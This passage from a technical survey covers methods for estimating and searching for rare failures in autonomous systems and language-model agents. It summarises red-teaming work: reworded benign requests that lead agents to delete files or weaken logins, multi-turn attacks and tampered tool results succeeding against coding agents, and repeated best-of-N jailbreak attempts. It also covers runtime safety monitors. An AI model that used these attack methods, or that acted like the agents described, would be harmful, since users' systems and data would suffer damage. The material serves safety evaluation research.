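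The chains that found nothing passed the standard test for convergence, the Gelman–Rubin statistic. It checks whether separate chains give similar results, which they do when they have all missed the same event.

### Smooth thresholds for driving and control

Simulators of cars and aircraft usually supply a good closeness score, such as the smallest distance to another vehicle. Neural bridge sampling, the method that Sinha and colleagues introduced in 2020, also makes use of the score's slope. Let x be the simulated conditions, f(x) the safety score (higher is safer) and γ the value at or below which a run counts as a failure. The method samples conditions with a probability proportional to

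P(x) × exp(−β × the amount by which f(x) exceeds γ),

and raises β in stages. Failures keep their full weight, and safe runs fade gradually as β grows. Multilevel splitting is the special case in which runs on the wrong side of a threshold disappear at once.

The smooth version lets the method use gradients, which show how a small change in the conditions, such as a pedestrian's speed, would change the safety score. The method uses them to move runs towards failure, while the other staged methods make random changes and keep the ones that help. Normalizing flows reshape the distributions of neighbouring stages so that they overlap more, which reduces the error in the estimated ratio between them. Sinha and colleagues applied the method to rocket design and to comparing two learned driving systems. An agent that works with text and files has no such gradient, because its tokens are discrete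 and actions such as deleting a folder are not differentiable.

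## Searching for failures without measuring their rate

Importance sampling and staged methods keep track of probabilities so that the tester can estimate μ. A tester who only wants to know whether an agent can fail doesn't need those probabilities and can use every run to search for failures. Stanford AI Lab's *black box safety validation* distinguishes finding any failure from finding the most likely one, and search methods can do either. These methods can find failures that direct sampling would almost never reach, but the number they find depends on the search as well as the agent.

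### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most probable failure, because in many settings some failure is nearly always possible, as when an oncoming car swerves at the last moment. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, software that tells pilots to climb or descend when aircraft get too close.

A learning program plays the opponent. At each step of a simulation it chooses a disturbance, such as another pilot's turn, and its total reward has three parts:

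- for each disturbance x, it receives ln p(x), where p(x) is the disturbance's likelihood, so improbable disturbances cost more;
- if the run ends in failure, it receives a fixed bonus;
- if the run ends safely, it pays a penalty equal to the miss distance, such as the smallest gap between the two aircraft.

As in the shortest-path method described earlier, the logarithms make the highest-scoring failure the most probable one. The miss distance lets the learner improve before it has caused any failures.

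Suppose the learner chooses the 20-step agent's actions, losing 0.05 points for each usual action and 9.2 for each unusual one. A run that ends in failure loses at least 10.2 points in total, for one deletion and 19 usual actions, while a safe run can lose as little as 1.0. The bonus and the miss penalty must therefore add up to more than 9.2, or the learner will score best by never causing a failure.

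Lee and colleagues could not see the internal state of ACAS X, so their learner chose the seed of the simulator's random-number generator at each step. The same seeds always reproduce the same flight, so the learner could return to a promising moment and try different seeds from there. Doing this with a language-model agent would require tools and arithmetic that give identical results every time.

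The search found near-collisions from 18 of 100 starting positions with two aircraft, and from 25 of 100 with three. In a separate test with two aircraft, direct sampling found none in the same computing time. Some of the three-aircraft failures came from a design flaw the developers already knew about, in which all three aircraft received conflicting messages and the software gave them all the same climb rate to follow.

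The 18% is not a failure rate. A later version of ACAS X had a near-collision probability of 0.017% in about six million simulated encounters based on the same air traffic model.

### One failure, many copies

The most probable failure may account for very little of μ, about 2% for the 20-step agent. If the learner reported a deletion at step 7 and the developer prevented deletions only at that step, μ would fall by just 5%.

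Searches also tend to find the same failure repeatedly, because a learner repeats whatever earned a reward and a slightly altered copy of a successful run usually scores almost as well. Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, warn that a search may settle on the most likely failure, the most egregious one or the first it finds. When they tested a balancing pendulum, adaptive stress testing focused on a single failure mode. A search on a language-model agent might report a hundred differently worded commands that all delete the same folder and need the same fix.

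One remedy is to reward variety. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) added a reward for dissimilar trajectories and found a more diverse set of failures. Rewarding variety is harder with text, because two commands can look different and do the same damage.

### Learning from weaker agents

Adaptive stress testing works much better when a test measures how close each run came to failure (the miss distance), but many tests don't. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) showed how to search when each run reports only failure or success. They tested neural networks trained by trial and error to keep a simulated humanoid standing or drive a simulated car.

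One humanoid agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes after training on 300,000. To have a 95% chance of seeing it fall even once, direct sampling would need more episodes than the training had used. The team's solution was to learn from earlier versions of the agent, which fell much more often:

1. During training, record each starting condition, the version of the agent and whether it failed.
2. Train a second network to predict the probability of failure from the starting condition and the version.
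3. To test the final agent, draw many ordinary starting conditions and run the agent only from the one with the highest predicted risk. Repeat with new conditions until the agent fails.

Uesato and colleagues tried this on five humanoid agents and five car agents. The median number of episodes needed to find a failure fell from 110,000 to 33 for the humanoid and from 1,000 to 5 for the car. Training the predictor took 70 minutes, and finding a humanoid failure then took about 6 minutes instead of 77 hours.

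They also tried to pick the most reliable of 50 versions of the humanoid agent. Under direct sampling, 36 versions never failed, so the test could not rank those 36. When they instead made estimates with the predictor, using reweighting to recover a rate, they picked a version more than three times as reliable as the one picked by direct sampling.

The method assumes that weaker agents and the final agent fail in related ways. In the simplest case, the probability of failure is a product,

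f(x, θ) = g(x) × h(θ),

where g(x) is the difficulty of starting condition x and h(θ) is how prone version θ is to failure. The early versions supply plenty of failures from which to learn g. The predictor may still get h wrong for the final agent, but this doesn't affect the search, because h multiplies every condition's risk by the same amount and leaves their order unchanged. If the final agent fails in entirely new ways, the order itself will be wrong, and Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is then insufficient.

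That is a serious concern for language models, because a new version can have faults that earlier ones lacked. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, so a predictor trained on the failures of earlier models would have had no examples of it. The predictor also chooses only the starting condition, so it helps find failures that arise from unusual situations, but not those that arise when an agent makes an unusual choice in an ordinary situation.

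### Sampling a spread of failures

Some newer methods try to produce failures in roughly the proportions in which they would really occur. Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, use a diffusion model, a type of network best known for generating images, to generate disturbances:

1. Simulate the system with ordinary disturbances and record how close each run came to failure.
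2. Train the diffusion model to generate disturbances that bring the system to a requested distance from failure.
3. Request disturbances at distances between the current threshold and actual failure, simulate them, and record the true distances.
4. Move the threshold closer to failure, so that 30% to 50% of the new runs pass it. Retrain the model on the most dangerous runs collected so far, and repeat until the threshold reaches failure.

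The results were checked against 1,000 real failures for each system, collected by direct sampling. For a simulated lunar lander that fails about once in 1.8 million runs, collecting these took two billion runs and 520 days of processor time. A real failure counted as covered if at least one generated trajectory was among its close neighbours.

| Method | Lander: runs that fail | Lander: real failures covered | F-16: runs that fail | F-16: real failures covered |
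|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive stress testing | 91% | 3% | 41% | 0.2% |
| Cross-entropy method | 0% | none | 42% | 34% |
| Diffusion model | 67% | 88% | 69% | 98% |

On the lander, a tester who compared methods only by how often runs failed would choose adaptive stress testing, which covered almost none of the real failures. But calculating coverage requires a large collection of real failures, which a new system lacks. The method also relies on numerical disturbances and a miss distance, so it can't be applied directly to agents that work with text.

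*Failure Analysis of Autonomous Systems with RL-Guided MCMC Sampling* (Lipkis and Agogino, 2025) instead uses adaptive stress testing to find the most probable failure, then starts a Markov chain from it. The chain makes random changes to the run and rejects any that make it safe. It accepts or rejects the others according to how probable the resulting failure is, so that in the long run it visits failures in proportion to their probability. However, because the chain never passes through safe runs, it can reach a separate failure mode only if a single change takes it there. Lipkis and Agogino tested the method on two simple problems.

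### Ordinary requests that end in harm

A language-model agent usually has no miss distance (a measure of how close a run came to failure), but another language model can read an attempt that didn't produce a failure and suggest what to change. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (Jones, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea in a search called AutoElicit, which starts from harmless computer tasks and looks for small changes in wording that lead an agent to cause damage.

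One model proposes a harm that could plausibly occur during a task and a slightly altered request. Other models check that the request sounds like something a user might write, has a safe interpretation and doesn't ask for the harm. The agent then carries out the request. If nothing goes wrong, the first model studies the run and revises the request, up to ten times. The realism check serves a similar purpose to the likelihood penalty in adaptive stress testing, but it doesn't calculate how often users would write such a request.

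In one case, the task was to create a restricted account for remote access. After a subtle change in wording, the agent turned on password logins for the whole system, which made every account easier to attack.

The team started from 361 altered requests based on 66 tasks. For Claude 4.5 Haiku, the search found harm from 72.5% of the requests involving the operating system and 60.8% of those involving several applications. These figures include only tasks that had produced no harm in five runs with the original wording.

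Some of the harm found with altered wording may be due to the extra runs rather than the wording. If an agent caused harm in 10% of runs with the original wording, five runs would all be safe 59% of the time, and ten more runs with the same wording would include at least one harmful run 65% of the time. A fairer comparison would give the original wording as many runs as the altered versions.

The judge also made mistakes. When people checked a sample, about 80% of the harms it had reported were genuine. Claude 4.5 Opus was tested on a set of operating-system requests chosen because they had caused Haiku's worst failures. The judge reported harm for 93% of these requests, but people confirmed it for only 57%.

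Many of the failures were variants of each other. An automated analysis sorted 437 requests that made Haiku fail into 99 categories, and then into 29 broader groups. In one recurring pattern, a vague request to clean up files led the agent to delete too much. These 29 groups are still much more useful to a developer than 437 instances of the same failure.

### Deliberate attacks at scale

Feng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale*, describe Vera, a search in which the opponent may be openly malicious. It works in four stages:

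1. A language model goes through about 800 research papers and compiles lists of 124 kinds of harm, 77 attack methods and 30 types of environment.
2. Vera combines entries from the lists into 39,078 possible goals for an attacker, and turns 1,600 of them into working tests. Each test has a prepared environment, such as an inbox containing a password, and a program that checks whether the harm occurred.
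3. A second model, playing the attacker, talks to the agent for up to ten turns and changes its approach in response to what the agent does.
4. The checking program looks first at what changed in the environment, and then at the agent's tool calls. It considers the agent's words only when the words themselves are the harm, as when an agent reveals a password.

The team ran the tests on four agent programs with several underlying models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3. In one setting the attacker controlled only the user's messages, and in the other it could also alter what the agent's tools returned. These are the shares of attacks that succeeded:

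| Agent program | Messages only | Messages and tool results |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 95.2% | 93.1% |
| Codex | 91.1% | 95.8% |
| OpenClaw | 82.8% | 89.1% |
| Hermes | 93.4% | 97.8% |
| Average | 90.6% | 93.9% |

The results are strong evidence that a persistent attacker could make these agents cause many kinds of harm, but they don't measure how often the agents fail in use. If one session in 10,000 involved a comparable attacker, a 90.6% success rate would add only about 0.009 percentage points to the overall failure rate. The results also don't measure how often the agents cause harm without an attacker. Feng and colleagues also ran harmless versions of the tests, but the average score on these, 70.5%, is the share of legitimate tasks the agents completed.

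Vera can also miss harm. When the attacking model reports that it has failed, the software records the run as safe without checking the environment, so accidental damage during the run may go uncounted.

Vera starts from a long list of harms, which keeps it from using all its runs on one failure mode. But the list comes from published research, so Vera is poorly suited to finding a kind of harm that nobody has written about.

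### What a search result proves

Finding a failure proves that the agent can fail in that way, provided the judge is right and the situation could really occur. If the tester knows the trajectory's probability, as in a tree search, that probability is a lower limit on μ.

When a reworded request causes a failure, evaluators still don't know how often the agent fails on that request or how often users write anything like it. They can measure the first rate by direct sampling.

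Counting found failures doesn't give a reliable comparison between systems either. Lee and colleagues searched for near-collisions that happened with ACAS X but not with TCAS, the system it was to replace, and then for the reverse. They found 28 for ACAS X and 39 for TCAS, a TCAS-to-ACAS X ratio of 1.4. Many of these near-collisions shared a starting position, and counting each position once gives 10 and 22, a ratio of 2.2. Large direct simulations gave ratios from 1.2 to 2.2, depending on the set of encounters. All of these results indicate that ACAS X is safer, but the searches can't show by how much.

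A search that finds no failures proves even less. Lee and colleagues write that when their search found no near-collision, they could not tell whether it had missed one or whether none was possible from that starting position. The rule of three gives no limit on μ here, because the search may have run all its trajectories where failures don't occur.

In one experiment, Uesato and colleagues tried a simple alternative to their predictor: they restarted each final agent from the conditions in which it had failed during training. One humanoid agent had learned to handle all of those conditions, so the search found no failures, although the agent still fell from other starting conditions.

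Testers can learn more from a search that finds no failures if they first try the search on agents with known failures. If it finds most of those failures, finding none in a new agent is some evidence that the agent doesn't fail in similar ways, but only weak evidence about other kinds of failure.

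## Estimating rates from simplified models and extrapolation

If neither sampling nor searching has found a failure, a tester can still estimate how likely one is by assuming something about unobserved behaviour. For example, they might assume that an agent's next move depends only on a short description of its current situation, or that the riskiest requests follow a smooth curve. With such an assumption, N runs can give an estimate far below one in N. But the runs usually can't confirm the assumption, because it matters most where there are no data.

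### A small map learned from logged runs

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *ProbGuard*, describe a monitor that watches an agent at work and steps in when a failure looks likely. (The August 2025 version was called Pro2Guard.) It uses a Markov chain in which each state is a rough description of the situation, and the probabilities come from logs:

1. Write down the yes-or-no questions that a safety rule depends on. For a rule against putting a fork in a running microwave, these are whether the object is a fork, whether it is in the microwave and whether the microwave is on. Each possible combination of answers is a state.
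2. Translate the logged runs into sequences of states and count the moves. If nᵢ moves leave state i and nᵢⱼ of them go to state j, the estimated probability of that move is (nᵢⱼ + c) / (nᵢ + c × kᵢ). Here kᵢ is the number of moves that are possible from state i, and c is a small constant that keeps a possible but unseen move from getting a probability of zero.
3. Calculate each state's risk, R, which is the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state from it. R is 1 for unsafe states and 0 for safe endings. For any other state, R is the average risk of the states that can follow it, weighted by the probabilities from step 2.
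4. During a new run, look up the risk of the current state. If it exceeds a threshold, stop the agent, ask the user or tell the model to reconsider.

A chain can combine parts of different runs, so it can estimate the risk of a trajectory that never appeared in the logs. Suppose the logs contain 1,000 runs of an ordinary task, and in one of them the agent gained administrator rights and did no harm. They also contain 1,000 maintenance runs in which the agent had these rights from the start, and in ten of these it deleted the customer database. Ignoring the constant c, the estimated risk of a deletion in the ordinary task is about 0.001 × 0.01, or one in 100,000.

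Wang and colleagues tested the monitor on simulated household tasks that could lead to unsafe behaviour. They compared it with AgentSpec, a monitor that applies fixed rules when a violation is about to happen.

| Monitor | Runs that became unsafe | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| AgentSpec | 19.8% | 59.4% |
| Pro2Guard, stop at 10% risk | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Pro2Guard, stop at 50% risk | 21.4% | 41.1% |
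| Pro2Guard, reconsider at 10% risk | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Stopping the agent when its predicted risk reached 10% prevented nearly all the unsafe runs, but the agent then finished only one task in ten. With a threshold of 50%, Pro2Guard did worse than AgentSpec on both safety and task completion. These results measure how well the interventions work but don't test whether the predicted risks are accurate.

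In seven simulated driving scenarios, the monitor predicted every violation at a threshold of 30%, between 0.8 and 39 seconds ahead. At 70%, it predicted the violation in only one scenario. A 30% threshold may not be very selective, though, since in one scenario the chain gave a collision risk of 47% to a nearly stationary car with no priority vehicle or pedestrian ahead. The paper's later version reports warnings up to 15.8 seconds ahead at a threshold that caused no false alarms.

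### A merged state that hides a dangerous history

The monitor's statistical guarantee is that the learned chain's risks are within a chosen margin of the true chain's, at a chosen confidence level, if the logs contain enough moves out of every state. In the paper's example, which has ten states, a margin of 0.05 and 99% confidence, the guarantee requires about 1,087 recorded moves out of one of the states. By the same formula, a margin of 0.0001 would require about 240 million. The "true chain" is a chain over the same rough states, so the guarantee depends on the agent behaving like one.

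The estimate in the administrator example can be wrong because the chain has a single state for an agent with administrator rights, however the agent got them. Suppose that in the ordinary task the agent can get them only by using a password nobody gave it, and that it then deletes the database half the time. The true risk is then 0.001 × 0.5, or one in 2,000, which is 50 times the chain's estimate. Nothing in the logs contradicts the chain, because the one run that gained these rights had an even chance of ending safely. Logging more maintenance runs would make the 1% figure more precise without reducing the error. The tester could split the state according to how the agent got the rights, but would first have to suspect that this matters.

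Some statistical tests check for this problem. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) fits chains to agent logs and tests whether adding a memory of the previous state improves the fit enough to justify the extra parameters. It also compares how quickly the chain and a separate set of runs reach success. On seven simulated agent systems, the chain's predicted chance of success by a given step was off by at most 5.3 percentage points. Neither check would help in the administrator example, because one run can't justify extra parameters, and a failure rate of one in 2,000 hardly changes the success curve.

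The constant added to the counts can also make the estimated probability of a rare failure much too high. That paper uses a constant of 1, so in a chain with eight intermediate states, a state visited 1,000 times without a failure gets an estimated failure probability of about one in 1,000 per visit, even if the true rate is one in a billion.

### Forecasting the riskiest of many requests

A model may answer 1,000 requests safely and still have been much closer to an unsafe answer on some than on others. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these differences to forecast what will happen when the model receives many more requests:

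1. Draw requests from the mix expected in use, and estimate the probability p of an unsafe answer to each.
2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln S(ψ) = b − kψ, where S(ψ) is the share of requests that score above ψ.
4. Extend the line to the point where S is 1/n. The score there gives a forecast of p for the riskiest of n requests.

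On this line, every tenfold increase in the number of requests divides −ln p by the same factor. Suppose p is one in a million for the riskiest of 100 requests and one in 10,000 for the riskiest of 1,000. Between the two, −ln p falls from 13.8 to 9.2, a factor of 1.5, and the forecast continues at that pace:

| Number of requests | p for the riskiest request | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.000001 | test |
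| 1,000 | 0.0001 | test |
| 10,000 | 0.002 | forecast |
| 100,000 | 0.017 | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 0.065 | forecast |

The method assumes that the highest scores have a Gumbel tail, in which the share of requests above a score falls exponentially as the score rises. The Gumbel distribution is one of the three shapes that, according to extreme value theory, the maximum of many independent draws tends towards under fairly general conditions. Jones and colleagues chose it by analogy with scaling laws, in which a model's loss falls steadily as training increases. They offer this as an intuition and don't claim to have proved it.

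As a stand-in for the probability of harm, most of the tests used the probability that the model would write one particular sentence containing dangerous information. This takes a single pass through the model to compute, but it understates the risk because the model could give the same information in many other words. Another stand-in was the probability of one key word in that sentence, given the words before it. This probability is higher, but it corresponds to an attacker who can write the beginning of the model's answer.

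The main test covered 19 chemical and biological topics, with 100,000 machine-written requests for each. Each forecast used 100 to 1,000 requests to predict the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for a simpler method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores. Forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time.

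A smaller experiment measured harm more directly. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered each of 10,000 requests at least 100 times, and an answer counted as harmful if it contained the key word. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, perhaps because these probabilities were high enough to measure by sampling.

The team also tested how different system prompts (a developer's standing instructions) affected Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. When no prompt in the small test made the misaligned answer more likely than not, forecasts of that answer's highest probability were off by 0.14 on average, compared with 0.18 for the simpler method. Answers to such questions may not predict what an agent does with real tools.

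For an agent, measuring p is the step that takes the most compute. Running 1,000 tasks 100 times each takes 100,000 runs, and 100 runs per task are still too few to measure a p much below 1%. Angell and colleagues suggest using their steered copies to estimate these smaller probabilities.

### How a second failure mode breaks the forecast

In the example above, the highest p forecast for 100,000 requests is 0.017. If the model answers each request once, the line implies about a 12% chance of at least one unsafe answer. Suppose, however, that one request in 50,000 contains an unusual file format that makes the model comply 90% of the time. A test of 1,000 requests has a 98% chance of including no such request, so the format would almost never affect the ten highest scores, and therefore the line. But 100,000 requests would contain two of them on average, and the true chance of at least one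 unsafe answer would be about 85%.

The line could fit the ten points perfectly and still be wrong, because all ten come from the first failure mode. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that an evaluation set may be too small to capture the extreme tail. They also assume that test requests come from the same distribution as requests in real use. Replaying real traffic, as in deployment simulation, helps satisfy that assumption but doesn't make the unusual format more common in a small sample.

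### Many attempts at the same request

An attacker can also send the same harmful request repeatedly, perhaps with small changes, until the model complies. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, forecast how many requests will eventually succeed. Their method, SABER, assumes that each request has a fixed chance of success per attempt and that these chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The share of requests that still haven't succeeded after N attempts is then approximately

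U(N) = U(n) × (n / N)ᵃ,

where n is the number of attempts in the test and a is a parameter of the beta distribution. The tester estimates a from the number of successes on each request. A small a means that many requests hardly ever succeed, so U falls slowly.

The tests of SABER covered 159 harmful requests, three attack methods, two models and two judges. Using 100 attempts per request, SABER forecast the share of requests that would succeed within 1,000 attempts, with an average error of 1.7 percentage points. A simpler forecast had an average error of 12.0 points. It treated each request's observed success rate as its true rate, so it assumed that a request with no successes in 100 attempts would never succeed. In one test on GPT-4.1-mini, the simpler forecast was 77.2%, SABER's was 89.4% and the actual figure was 92.6%. SABER's forecast was too low in nine of the 12 combinations of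 attack, model and judge, and underestimating is the more dangerous error for a safety estimate.

The ranking of attack methods can also change as the number of attempts increases. Against GPT-4.1-mini, randomly altering a request's letters and capitalisation succeeded less often than a trained attack model on the first attempt, but more often within 15 attempts. Developers who choose a defence based on first-attempt results might therefore target the wrong attack.

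SABER's assumption about the hardest requests to break can be wrong if there is a rare second failure mode. Suppose the beta distribution has a = 0.05 and its other parameter is 1, so 23% of requests have succeeded after 100 attempts each. If every request can also succeed in a second way, with a chance of one in 5,000 per attempt, that figure rises only to 24%, and SABER would forecast about 40% after 10,000 attempts. The true figure would be about 92%, because the second failure mode alone would succeed on 86% of requests by then.

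The formula also implies that every request eventually succeeds, so it would overestimate the risk if some requests can never succeed. Feng and colleagues warn that the fitted parameters describe one set of requests with one attack, model and judge, and may change if any of these changes.

### Rare outputs from random inputs

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies a narrower problem in which only the input is random. The model uses greedy decoding, and the task is to estimate how often a random input makes it output a certain token next. In the work on biased copies, by contrast, the prompt is fixed and the outputs vary.

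"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" tested estimation methods on three small models, with one, two and four layers, and eight sources of random text, such as hexadecimal characters, Python code fragments and English words. The researchers ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs from each source to find the true probabilities of output tokens. They then chose target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵ and allowed each estimation method only 65,536 model calls. Direct sampling with that budget would usually find no examples of a target token.

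Two of the methods apply importance sampling to the input. The first, ITGIS, uses gradients to measure how much each possible input token tends to raise the model's score for the target. It then samples helpful tokens more often at each position, measures the gradients again on the new inputs, and corrects the estimate with importance weights. Because it treats the positions separately, it can miss a target that appears only when two input tokens match. The second, MHIS, uses a random walk that changes one token at a time to sample whole inputs, favouring those that give the target a high score.

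Both methods need to find an input that produces the target, which can be impossible. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic hash function. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a given hash, but it is easy to estimate the hash's probability by treating the output as random.

Their alternative, activation extrapolation, estimates the probability from the model's internal activations without finding such an input. The main version, quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), works as follows:

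1. Run the model on n ordinary inputs and record the activations just before it scores the possible next tokens.
2. Split each set of activations into two uncorrelated parts, one along a direction that favours the target and one containing everything else.
3. Combine the first part from every input with the second part from every input, which gives n² artificial sets of activations.
4. Count the share of these that would make the model write the target.

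Pairing the two parts across 65,536 inputs gives about 4.3 billion combinations, and sorting them lets the software count without checking each one. The method assumes that the two parts are independent, a stronger condition than being uncorrelated. Suppose the model writes the target only when both parts are unusually high, and each is high in one input in 10,000. QLD would estimate a probability of one in 100 million. But if one input in a million contains a phrase that raises both parts, the true probability is about 100 times higher, and 94% of samples of 65,536 inputs would not include the phrase.

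In Wu and Hilton's tests, importance sampling did best, followed by QLD. A simpler extrapolation, which fitted a normal distribution to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score, was barely better than giving every token the same estimate.

### What better evaluation changed

The ranking depended on how Wu and Hilton scored the estimates. Their error measure is infinite when an estimate is zero, and several methods often returned zero. They therefore adjusted each method's estimates with the formula a × (estimate)ᶜ + b, choosing a, b and c to minimise the error against the known true probabilities. Adding b turned the zeros into small positive numbers. A tester with a real model couldn't make this adjustment, because it requires the probabilities they are trying to find.

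*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, a July 2026 paper by Parulekar and Liu, scores the unadjusted estimates instead. Its loss for a true probability μ and an estimate μ̂ is

loss = ∫ (t − μ) / (t + ε)^α dt, from t = μ to t = μ̂,

where the small constant ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. At an α of 1.5, estimates that are ten times too high and ten times too low cost about the same. A higher α penalises underestimates more. To stop the more common tokens from dominating the average, the paper also multiplies each loss by μ^(α−2).

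It compares the older methods with a new one, GA-AMLS, which applies multilevel splitting to the model's activations. GA-AMLS fits a distribution with heavy tails to activations from ordinary inputs, then moves in stages towards activations that would produce the target. These are the average losses at an α of 1.5, where lower is better:

| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
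| MHIS | 456 | 453 | 380 |
| ITGIS | 225 | 443 | 707 |
| QLD | 67 | 54 | 47 |
| GA-AMLS | 17 | 51 | 28 |

Importance sampling went from best to worst, mainly because its estimates for the rarest tokens were often zero. Parulekar and Liu also fixed a bug in the public QLD software, which improved QLD's results.

The best method depends on which errors matter most. At an α of 2, which penalizes underestimates heavily, QLD had the lowest average loss for all three models because it tends to overestimate. For the four-layer model, its loss was 857, compared with 4,547 for GA-AMLS and more than 270,000 for each importance-sampling method. A developer looking for catastrophic risks might accept QLD's false alarms, but its estimates would be a poor basis for deciding which of many risks to fix first.

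Even GA-AMLS is often far off. Depending on the model and the source of inputs, the standard deviation of its error across tokens was between 0.7 and 3.1 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.6 to 1.8 for QLD. Repeated runs on the same token nearly always agreed closely, so repeating an estimate wouldn't reveal the error. GA-AMLS also took 300 to 400 times as long as QLD, and it can find activations that no real input would produce. The true probabilities are uncertain too. A token with a probability of 10⁻⁹ appears only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, which gives a standard error of about 48%.

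A later paper, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), avoids sampling altogether by calculating how the distribution of possible inputs changes as it passes through a network's layers. This method beats direct sampling on wide, simple networks with random weights, but language models acquire structure during training that those networks lack.

Both studies of language models used random strings of independent tokens rather than text written by people. They also defined failure as a single output token, which Wu and Hilton note would be easy to filter out in practice. An agent's failures usually involve many tokens and several tool calls, and neither study tests whether its methods can estimate the probability of such failures.

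## How much of the danger a check has covered

There are several ways to measure how much of the danger a check has covered, and a check can reach 99% on one of them and zero on all the others.

### Four measures of coverage

Covered mass is the total probability, under the deployed agent, of the distinct trajectories that the check examined. It includes safe trajectories, so a tester may prefer to ask what share of μ the check found, or how many of the agent's failure modes. None of these measures distinguishes a trivial failure from a disaster. If c(τ) is the cost of the damage that trajectory τ does, the expected harm per run is

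the sum of P(τ) × J(τ) × c(τ) over all trajectories τ,

and the tester can ask what share of this total the check found.

Suppose an agent that pays invoices can fail in three ways:

| Failure mode | Probability per run | Loss | Expected loss per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays an invoice twice | 0.001 | $100 | $0.10 |
| Pays the wrong supplier | 0.0001 | $10,000 | $1 |
| Deletes the accounts | 0.000001 | $10 million | $10 |

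Its failure probability is about 0.0011 and its expected loss is $11.10 per run. Three possible checks give very different results:

| Check | Covered mass | Share of μ found | Failure modes found | Share of expected loss found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examines only probable trajectories, all of them safe | 99% | 0% | 0 of 3 | 0% |
| Examines the same trajectories and every double payment | 99.1% | 91% | 1 of 3 | 0.9% |
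| Searches only for deleted accounts, and finds every such trajectory | 0.0001% | 0.09% | 1 of 3 | 90% |

Examining 99% of the mass without finding a failure proves only that μ is at most 1%, which is nine times its true value.

Of these measures, a tester can normally calculate only covered mass, because the others are shares of an unknown total (μ, the number of failure modes or the expected harm). But covered mass is close to zero for most real agents, because each long trajectory is so improbable that even a billion of them together have almost no probability.

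Weighting failures by severity requires a cost for each one, and the result can depend heavily on those costs. If backups cut the loss from deleted accounts to $100,000, payments to the wrong supplier would account for 83% of the expected loss.

Some automated red-teaming studies report several measures instead of combining them into one number. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) separately reports the rate of finding new failures, their severity, and how many of six threat categories they cover. *ASPIRE* (2026) measures how evenly the failures it finds are spread over types of damage, attack methods and places where the attacker hid instructions. One of its measures is normalised entropy, which is 1 for a perfectly even spread and 0 if every failure is in one category.

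The penalty this measure gives a search for missing a rare category can be small, although *ASPIRE* describes it as heavy. If 100 failures are spread almost evenly over three of four categories, the score is 0.79. Replacing one of them with a failure from the missing category raises the score only to 0.82. A count of the categories found would show the change more clearly, because it would rise from three to four.

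### The chance of something never seen

A tester can estimate the total probability of what a sample missed without knowing what it was. The method comes from wartime codebreaking at Bletchley Park. I. J. Good published it in 1953, and *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) describes it as the result of a collaboration with Alan Turing. If f₁ is the number of kinds of thing that appeared exactly once in n independent samples, then

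probability that the next sample is of a kind never seen ≈ f₁ / n.

A sample that is the only one of its kind would have been new to anyone who had seen only the other n − 1 samples. The share of such samples therefore indicates how often the next sample will be of a new kind.

Suppose two agents each fail ten times in 10,000 rollouts, so the estimate of μ is 0.001 for both. The first agent failed the same way every time. Because no failure mode appeared exactly once, the Good–Turing estimate for new failure modes is zero, and fixing the known failure should remove most of the danger. The second agent failed in ten different ways, so its Good–Turing estimate is 10/10,000, or 0.001, which is all of μ. A tester would expect this result from an agent with 1,000 failure modes, each with a one-in-a-million chance of occurring in a rollout. For that agent, fixing the ten observed failures would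 leave 99% of the danger.

The estimate doesn't show which failure modes are missing or how much damage they do, and it is imprecise when failures are rare. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) quotes a general guarantee that, for n rollouts, the chance of the unseen probability exceeding its expected value by ε or more is at most e^(−ε²n). For 10,000 rollouts and 95% confidence, ε is 1.7 percentage points, which is 17 times either agent's total failure probability.

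If the test finds no failures at all, the Good–Turing estimate for failure modes is zero, which is no more informative than estimating μ as zero. Software testers faced this problem in fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. *STADS* (2018) suggested counting kinds of program behaviour instead, such as the paths that inputs take through the code. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, set out the reasoning:

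chance of a new bug ≤ chance of any new behaviour ≤ expected number of new behaviours in the next run.

An agent tester could define a rollout's kind as the combination of tools and commands it uses. The limit then holds only if a new failure would also produce a new combination. An agent that deletes the wrong folder with a command it uses every day would not produce a new combination.

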